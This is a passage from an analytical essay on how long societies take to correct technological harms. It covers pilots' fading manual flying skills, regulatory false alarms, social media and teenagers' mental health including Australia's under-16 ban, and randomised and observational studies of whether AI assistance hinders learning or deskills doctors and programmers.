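Training did not reliably make up for the lost practice. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand, and only five of the 19 training plans that the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. One pilot who tested others for the FAA said that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because this reduces the risk of a mistake while being graded. Tests taken this way could not show whether pilots could fly without the autopilot.

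The FAA had not checked whether its 2013 alert had led to more manual flying. It could not have done so, because it had no count of manual flying from before the alert and no method for making one afterwards. Many airliners already record how they are flown, so a lack of recording equipment was not the problem.

The auditors recommended that the FAA set standards for deciding whether pilots were getting enough manual practice. The FAA agreed, and said the 2013 rule already dealt with this. It did not explain how it knew the rule's training would be enough, and the auditors left the recommendation open. The FAA also declined to base training on measures of how well pilots monitor the automation, though it promised guidance on their monitoring duties.

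### Why practice is hard to restore

By 2016, air traffic had begun to depend on automation. Above 29,000 feet, controllers could keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, which saved fuel and made room for more flights, but airlines had to use the autopilot to hold altitude precisely. The FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 automated procedures for departures, arrivals and approaches. Pilots therefore had fewer places to practise flying by hand, an example of what Collingridge called entrenchment.

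Some pilots also worry that flying by hand will get them into trouble, because airlines monitor flight data for unusual deviations and pilots who are out of practice will produce more of them. RASG-PA advises airlines to reassure pilots that they will not be punished, and to tolerate less precise flying while they regain their skill. It also cites a 2011 master's thesis which found that, after a break, pilots could regain up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice. If that is right, the necessary training might cost fairly little, though the finding doesn't cover pilots who never learned the skill.

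A second FAA alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), gave more detailed advice. It suggested that pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the whole flight. The FAA's much longer circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeated this advice and identified fading manual skill as a potential weakness. The circular is not legally binding, although it also explains how to meet some requirements that are.

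Both documents advise airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 how much practice pilots needed, and in 2022 the FAA still could not give airlines a figure.

### The position in 2026

Pilots still rarely fly by hand. In 2024, RASG-PA reported flight data from three large airlines showing that pilots flew manually for less than five minutes of an average flight. It also reported an international survey of 5,650 pilots, in which a significant number said their manual skills had declined.

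Regulators disagree about how much pilots should practise manual flying with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of its 2013 advice, EASA is more cautious about this than the FAA. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA decided that the concern did not justify a mandatory safety directive, and its recommendations remain voluntary.

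The warnings continued in 2026. In October, Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, made the same complaint that instructors had made to Wiener and Curry (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills*). In November, an American safety committee for general aviation, which includes private flying, warned that relying too much on the autopilot and losing hand-flying skill could contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

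Whether this counts as an uncorrected harm depends on the measure. Automation has done far more good than harm in terms of accidents, and regulators may have been right not to restrict it. But pilots still get very little practice at manual flying, and regulators still list fading skill as a concern, so the correction lag for skill is at least 46 years and still growing. The simulator training required since 2019 may have helped, but to find out, airlines would need to test pilots' manual skills regularly, without warning and with the automation off.

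## Social media and earlier false alarms: acting on disputed evidence

The warnings about lead, tobacco, vinyl chloride, CFCs and pilots' flying skills were all at least partly right. Many other warnings have been wrong, and acting on every warning would waste money and take useful things away from people. Governments had to decide what to do about social media before anyone knew how far the warnings about it were right. Since December 2025 Australia has required the main platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, although specialists still disagree about how much harm the platforms do.

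### How often warnings are wrong

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often governments regulate harmless things. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged the critics right about only four.

A case had to meet two conditions to count. Authorities must have imposed a measure, such as a ban or a warning label, because they suspected a risk. Later evidence must then have shown with "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. The researchers took this phrase from climate scientists, who use it for a probability of 67–95%. The four cases were:

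- **Southern corn leaf blight (1971):** the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting in case a maize disease came back, but it didn't.
- **Swine flu (1976):** the US government set out to vaccinate everybody against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin (1977):** the United States required warning labels on the sweetener because officials wrongly believed that it caused cancer in people.
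- **Food irradiation:** US regulators were reluctant to allow a treatment that kills germs in food.

The swine flu vaccination programme was the most harmful of these mistakes. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, one fatally, with a virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–1919. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this.

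The researchers judged that about a third of the 88 cases were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and rules that reduced one risk but increased another.

Cox (2007) replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives*, which welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the researchers had called many risks real on weak grounds. For example, they had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Cox argued that such criteria could make a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

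Whether acid rain counts as a false alarm depends on the criteria. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. Hansen and Tickner counted it as a real risk because it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, mostly at high altitude. A simple count of true and false alarms cannot show when a risk was real but much smaller than the original warning suggested.

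Four out of 88 is 4.5%, but this is not the share of all warnings that are wrong. The 88 cases were complaints about regulation, most of them from a handful of critical books. The study therefore shows that many of the critics' examples were poor ones. Cox's objection shows that four may be too low, but does not supply a better number. If all the unsettled cases, roughly 29, turned out to be harmless, the share would be:

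(4 + 29) ÷ 88 ≈ 38%

At least one of them has moved in that direction. Hansen and Tickner classed brain cancer from mobile phones as unsettled, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found moderately certain evidence that phones do not raise the risk. Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

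The count also leaves out every false warning that governments ignored. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner did not count this as a regulatory mistake. Many British parents still stopped vaccinating their children. For someone deciding whether to believe a new warning, this was a harmful false alarm.

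### Radio, comics, television and video games

All 88 cases concerned the environment or physical health, so they are a doubtful guide to media. Researchers can measure a chemical in blood or air and test it on animals, but an hour on social media might mean chatting with friends or looking at pictures of self-harm, and the same app may help one child and hurt another. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, so a link between the two does not show which causes which.

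Alarms about media have a long history. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940.

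In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Restrictive laws followed, but young people did not stop being violent. A US task force later called violent television programmes a major contributor to violence in society, although an important British study had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

Orben, a psychologist, argues that these panics repeat in four stages:

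1. People see children spending a lot of time on a new technology, and connect it with a social trend that already worries them.
2. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. The research is too slow to guide policy, and a newer technology takes over everyone's attention.

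Researchers waste a great deal of time in the third stage. They usually begin by asking whether the technology harms children in general, and only later ask which children, which content and which kinds of use. Then the next technology arrives and they return to the first question.

Public alarm about a new medium is so common that it is weak evidence of harm. But Orben's history does not prove the earlier alarms were false. People stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because anyone had shown radio was harmless. Researchers have tested video games more thoroughly. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour in about 1,000 British teenagers, though other psychologists still think there is a small effect.

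### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

In 2011, Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson warned about social media and depression in *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families*, written for the American Academy of Pediatrics. They described "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media, and suggested that the intensity of life online might trigger it. Other researchers criticised the evidence as thin.

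Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, made a much more influential case in 2017. In an *Atlantic* article that August, she wrote that American teenagers' mental health had begun to worsen around 2012, when smartphones were becoming common. In November, she and three colleagues published a study based on surveys of about 500,000 teenagers. They found that depressive symptoms had risen between 2010 and 2015, especially among girls, and that teenagers who spent more time on social media and smartphones reported more mental health problems.

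In US government surveys, the share of teenage girls who said they had felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The dispute is mainly about what caused the rise.

In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. That is a correlation of at most about 0.06 (0.06² ≈ 0.004). According to Future's *Amy Orben wanted to answer a very modern question*, the link was about as strong as the one between wellbeing and eating potatoes.

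Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt objected that this average combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. In 2022 they and two colleagues reanalysed some of the data and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between social media use and poor mental health in girls. A correlation of 0.2 would explain 4% of the variation, ten times as much as Orben and Przybylski had found. Much of the disagreement therefore came from which activities and groups each side averaged together.

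Averages may also hide differences by age and sex. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and others reported that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later in British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. But lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had caused the decline, and proposed keeping children off social media until 16. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Odgers thought troubled teenagers might simply use social media more, and that blaming it could distract people from causes such as poverty and violence.

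### What the experiments found

Researchers can separate cause from effect by choosing at random who gives up social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid some of about 1,700 American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to just over one point on an IQ scale. A larger experiment, which Meta helped to run, compared adults who left for six weeks with others who left for one. Leaving for longer improved wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

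Good experiments on children are scarce. In a Danish trial of 89 families with 181 children, published in 2024, some families cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week or less for two weeks. Their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation. That is a large change, but it came from giving up nearly all screens, and the parents who rated the children knew which group their family was in. When Christopher Ferguson combined 27 social media experiments in 2024, the average effect was about 0.09 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. Haidt and a colleague objected that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, so participants had time to miss social media but perhaps not to benefit from leaving it.

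A rough calculation puts the number in perspective. If sadness follows a normal curve, the rise from 36% to 57% of girls means that the average moved by about 0.54 standard deviations. An effect of 0.09 would account for:

0.09 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 17%

If the adult result also holds for teenage girls, which nobody has shown, social media could have caused about a sixth of the rise. Even an effect that small would matter. If 10% of a million teenagers are ill enough to need help, worsening their average mental health by 0.09 standard deviations would raise that share to 11.7%, or 17,000 more people. So Odgers could be right that social media did not cause most of the decline, and Haidt could also be right that it does enough harm to justify action.

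Haidt also argues that these experiments miss harm to whole groups. A girl who leaves Instagram for a month still has friends who are on it, so she doesn't get back the social life that teenagers had before. Robert Kehoe's lead studies had the same problem, because their control groups were contaminated. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, partly avoids this problem by comparing colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, much the same as in the Facebook experiment. But Facebook then was a website that students visited on a computer, so the result may have little bearing on phones.

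### The Surgeon General's advisory

In May 2023 Vivek Murthy, the US Surgeon General, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. He wrote that up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used social media, and that those who spent more than three hours a day on it had twice the risk of poor mental health. He also acknowledged benefits, such as support for isolated teenagers. His main conclusion was that there was too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children.

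Murthy wanted proof that social media was safe, the reverse of Kehoe's demand for proof that leaded petrol was harmful. But Murthy's advisory was not binding, and the figure about three hours came from a study that could not establish cause. Seven months after the advisory, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and did not find support for the claim that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

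Officials have no agreed standard for how much evidence justifies acting early. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European Union laws and rulings and found that lawmakers did not consistently follow the EU's own guidance on this. Courts were more consistent and required plausible evidence of a hazard. Social media would probably pass that test, since the experiments point to a small harm, but passing it would not settle how strict a rule should be.

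### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia's parliament passed its law in November 2024. In October, more than 140 specialists signed an open letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, but does not penalise children or their parents. The regulator listed ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

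The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the official evaluation, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the ban and about 1,000 of them three months after it began. Some of the results for children aged 10 to 15 and their parents were:

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
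| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership therefore fell by about a fifth. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. They also used messaging apps and online games more often than before, so some of the time they had spent on social media may have moved there. The survey had no comparison group of similar children without a ban, and three months is too short to reveal much about mental health.

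An independent study of 408 teenagers found even less change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or other people's accounts. Daily use was steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says Australia's ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). This doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because they can open new accounts. The government had already decided that companies were doing too little. In June 2026 it said it would double the maximum penalty (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties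 for tech firms*, 2026).

The most promising results are probably those about other people's behaviour. Many children joined, and many parents gave in, because all the other children had accounts. If fewer children believe that everyone is on social media, staying off it becomes easier. The evaluation will run until late 2027, so it may show whether this continues.

### The laws and trials of 2026

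Many governments followed Australia before knowing whether its law worked. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted more than 60 countries formally exploring age restrictions by October 2026, but only seven with bans in effect. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s. Brazil took a milder approach in March, with a law that requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to their parents', according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*.

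Enforcement has been difficult elsewhere too. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to check users' government identity documents. Perrino also notes that Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected or opposed full bans, and finds that governments generally prefer rules on safer design.

In the United States, much of the pressure has come through the courts. The Constitution's protection of free speech makes it hard to restrict media, even for children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies behind it did not prove that the games caused harm. Lawsuits over social media instead accused companies of designing addictive products and misleading the public.

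Internal documents helped these cases, as they had helped those against tobacco companies. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published research by Facebook, now Meta, in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This was much weaker evidence than the tobacco companies had, because it recorded only what girls believed about the app's effect.

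In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta, and a day later a Los Angeles jury ruled against both Meta and YouTube, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million for harm to the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The judge upheld the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July. These verdicts do not settle the scientific question, because a jury decides only whether a company is liable to a particular person.

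The largest case ended in August, a week into a trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states and other jurisdictions, and more than $1 billion to Texas, without admitting wrongdoing. The main terms, set out in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the terms will last ten years. The judge approved the main agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

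Meta can probably afford the settlement, since $17.1 billion over ten years is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that states will receive 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay the same amount between them. Like DuPont with CFCs, Meta wanted its competitors to face the same restrictions.

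### Why children made action possible

Tobacco companies spent decades arguing that adults were free to take risks. That argument is much weaker for a 12-year-old, and most people already accept age limits on alcohol and driving. In Australia, about two-thirds of parents supported the social media ban both before it began and three months later. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats together led the states' investigation of Meta.

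Yet the best experiments are on adults, and hardly any democracy restricts adults' use of social media. If the platforms lower wellbeing slightly at every age, the new laws for children address only a small part of the harm. Concern for children also drove the panics over radio and comics, so it makes action easier whether or not the warning is right. Some of the new rules for AI chatbots also focus on children.

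### The lag to the first binding rule

The lag depends on which warning and which law we count. Australia's social media ban for under-16s was the first national one, but China's revised law on protecting minors had required social networks to provide tools for limiting children's time on them since June 2021.

| Warning | Time until China's law took effect | Time until Australia's ban took effect |
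|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics report, March 2011 | 10 years 2 months | 14 years 8 months |
| Twenge's article, August 2017 | 3 years 10 months | 8 years 4 months |

The 2011 report counts as the first credible warning, so the lag to the first binding rule is about ten years. Counting from 2017 is better for judging how quickly governments responded once the warning was supported by data and had a large audience. Even the longest of these lags is much shorter than the 51-year lag before the US federal rule on leaded petrol.

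Governments acted on social media before there was strong evidence of harm, and there still isn't any. They also acted on lead in 1973 and CFCs in 1987 before the science was settled, but those laws greatly reduced exposure. Australia's social media law had reduced account-holding by only a fifth after three months, and nobody has shown a lasting fall in exposure or harm. If the harm is real, its correction lag is already more than 15 years.

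## AI and individual skill: what the studies have measured

The best research on AI and skill tests people after taking the AI away, whereas most research on social media asked people how they felt. Taking the AI away matters because someone can do very well with its help while learning nothing. Several randomised trials have found that people who practise with an ordinary chatbot do worse on their own immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had, and the two main studies, both on doctors, have conflicting results.

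### Pupils practising mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes, and included four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

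| | Practice score, compared with pupils without AI | Exam score, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tool was a success.

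Pupils were assigned to the tools at random, so this is the best evidence that a tool's design affects how much people learn. It is less clear which part of the design mattered. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, while GPT Base often made mistakes, so some pupils who used it may have done badly in the exam because they had practised wrong methods.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

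*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI users scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users' average was about a quarter lower (17 ÷ 67), a larger difference than the 17% fall in the Turkish trial. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

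Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the AI:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
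| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI, and they took only slightly longer than those who had the AI write everything. But these groups were very small, and the participants chose how to use the AI. Perhaps the more curious people asked more questions and would have learned more anyway.

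The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. A pilot with 20 people found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, but the main study found 0.74. Because the main study had only 52 participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The assistant in this study was a chatbot, so people had to ask it questions. Newer coding agents can write a whole program from a short instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using these agents, because users no longer have to work out what to ask.

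### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants solved problems with or without an assistant running on GPT-5. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

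| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The check removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

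In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to leave out. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the more reliable figure, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, about 61% of the people given AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. This fits the Turkish result, but again people chose how to use the tool. The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%. Like the group without AI, they had no help from it, so their higher score probably comes from the kind of person who ignores an AI when it is available.

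The AI users probably did worse once the help was gone because they had practised less and some of them tried less hard. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to make anyone forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers find unaided work more tiring by comparison. The AI had the correct solutions, so its mistakes can't explain the result. But the participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and people might persist longer when the outcome matters to them.

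### Polish endoscopists

An endoscopist examines the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the large bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The endoscopists had been doctors for nearly 28 years on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After AI was introduced, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days without it in the three months after.

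| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer of every 100 patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed the same.

This does not mean that the AI did more harm than good. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that a clinic uses AI for a share *p* of its colonoscopies, gains 8.1 points on those and loses 6 points on the rest. It breaks even when:

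8.1 × *p* = 6 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 43%

A clinic that used AI more often than that would find more adenomas overall, even though its doctors had become worse at finding them without it. Pilots' overall results can likewise improve while their skill declines.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak

The Polish study measured real work by very experienced doctors, which the short trials did not. But nobody decided at random which doctors would be exposed to AI, so the change it found combines several things:

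observed change = effect of AI + change in patients + anything else that changed over the winter

Patients in the later period were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations.

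A comparison with similar clinics that didn't use AI would have made it much easier to tell how much of the 6-point fall in the detection rate was due to AI. If the rate at those clinics had fallen by 4 points over the same winter, AI would probably account for only 2 of the 6 points. If it had stayed level, the evidence that AI caused the fall would be much stronger.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They used AI on some days and not on others, so they may have paid less attention when it was off. That lapse of attention might disappear within days if the clinic stopped using AI altogether, whereas lost skill takes time to rebuild.

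### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did remove the AI altogether. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres was:

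| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. (The less experienced group's 36.3% looks like a lasting gain, but it disappears after allowing for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.)

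This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish finding. The Norwegian study included so few doctors that its results are compatible with a fall among the experienced ones from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. It also counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. If AI makes doctors overlook mainly small adenomas, both results could be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

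Another reassuring result comes from Okumura and colleagues, whose work on AI-assisted colonoscopy prompted a published comment entitled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

### A year with cancer specialists

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and managers in a North American hospital group. The staff had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment, which must destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people work and explain their thinking aloud.

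Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one planner, who used to draw up three or four plans by hand, now often stopped after one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planners said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, cites this study by Ehsan and colleagues as evidence that AI gradually eroded expertise. That claim is stronger than the study supports, because Ehsan and colleagues did not test skills regularly and had no comparison group. In one workshop, they asked a couple of planners to make a plan without AI. It took longer than it used to, but the exercise was informal and had no precise baseline.

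The study is more useful for showing how a decline might start. Nobody made an obvious error, and the hospital's measures of speed and quality all looked good. The study also describes some simple remedies. One participant made at least one plan a week without AI, and a physicist's team competed to predict the AI's plan before running it. The researchers did not test whether these habits preserved skill.

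### Surveys and a study of brain activity

Some of the best-known claims about AI and thinking rest on weaker evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, found that people who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about their tasks. The survey recorded how much effort people believed they made and did not test how well they could think. Less effort may also be sensible for some tasks, such as checking a routine email.

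Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to do worse on measures of critical thinking. Using AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish these explanations.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues, recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. That is roughly what one would expect when ChatGPT does much of the writing, and it does not show damage or a lasting loss of ability. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which the researchers swapped the tools, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a regular ChatGPT user has to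 write alone.

### When people learned from AI

Some studies have found that AI helps people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who read help written by ChatGPT, which explained a method as a textbook would, improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from gains from help written by human tutors.

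Workers can also keep what they have learned from an AI when it is unavailable. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, who resolved about 15% more problems when an AI suggested replies. During outages, agents who had been using the system still worked faster than they had before they got it. The suggestions imitated the best agents, and people read each one before deciding whether to send it, so they saw many good examples. However, the outages were fairly short, and customer support may be easier to learn from examples than programming is.

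Other studies found no lasting benefit. Shen and Tamkin describe one in which AI improved people's performance on writing tasks, but the improvement did not carry over when they wrote alone. Consultants who did data analysis with AI also lost their new abilities when they no longer had the tool, though neither group ended up worse than it started.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools studies of university students, found that results did not differ significantly by platform, model version or length of use. This is compatible with the Turkish trial, where both tools ran on the same model but had different instructions. Whether a tool gives students the answer seems to matter more than which company made it.

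### Skills lost and skills never learned

The strongest results concern failure to acquire a skill, and the evidence for deskilling is thinner:

| Study | What it tests | When people worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Failure to acquire skill | Straight after practice |
| Shen and Tamkin | Failure to acquire skill | Straight after the tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Missed practice and reduced effort | Straight after using AI |
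| Budzyń and colleagues | Deskilling | On days without AI, over about three months |
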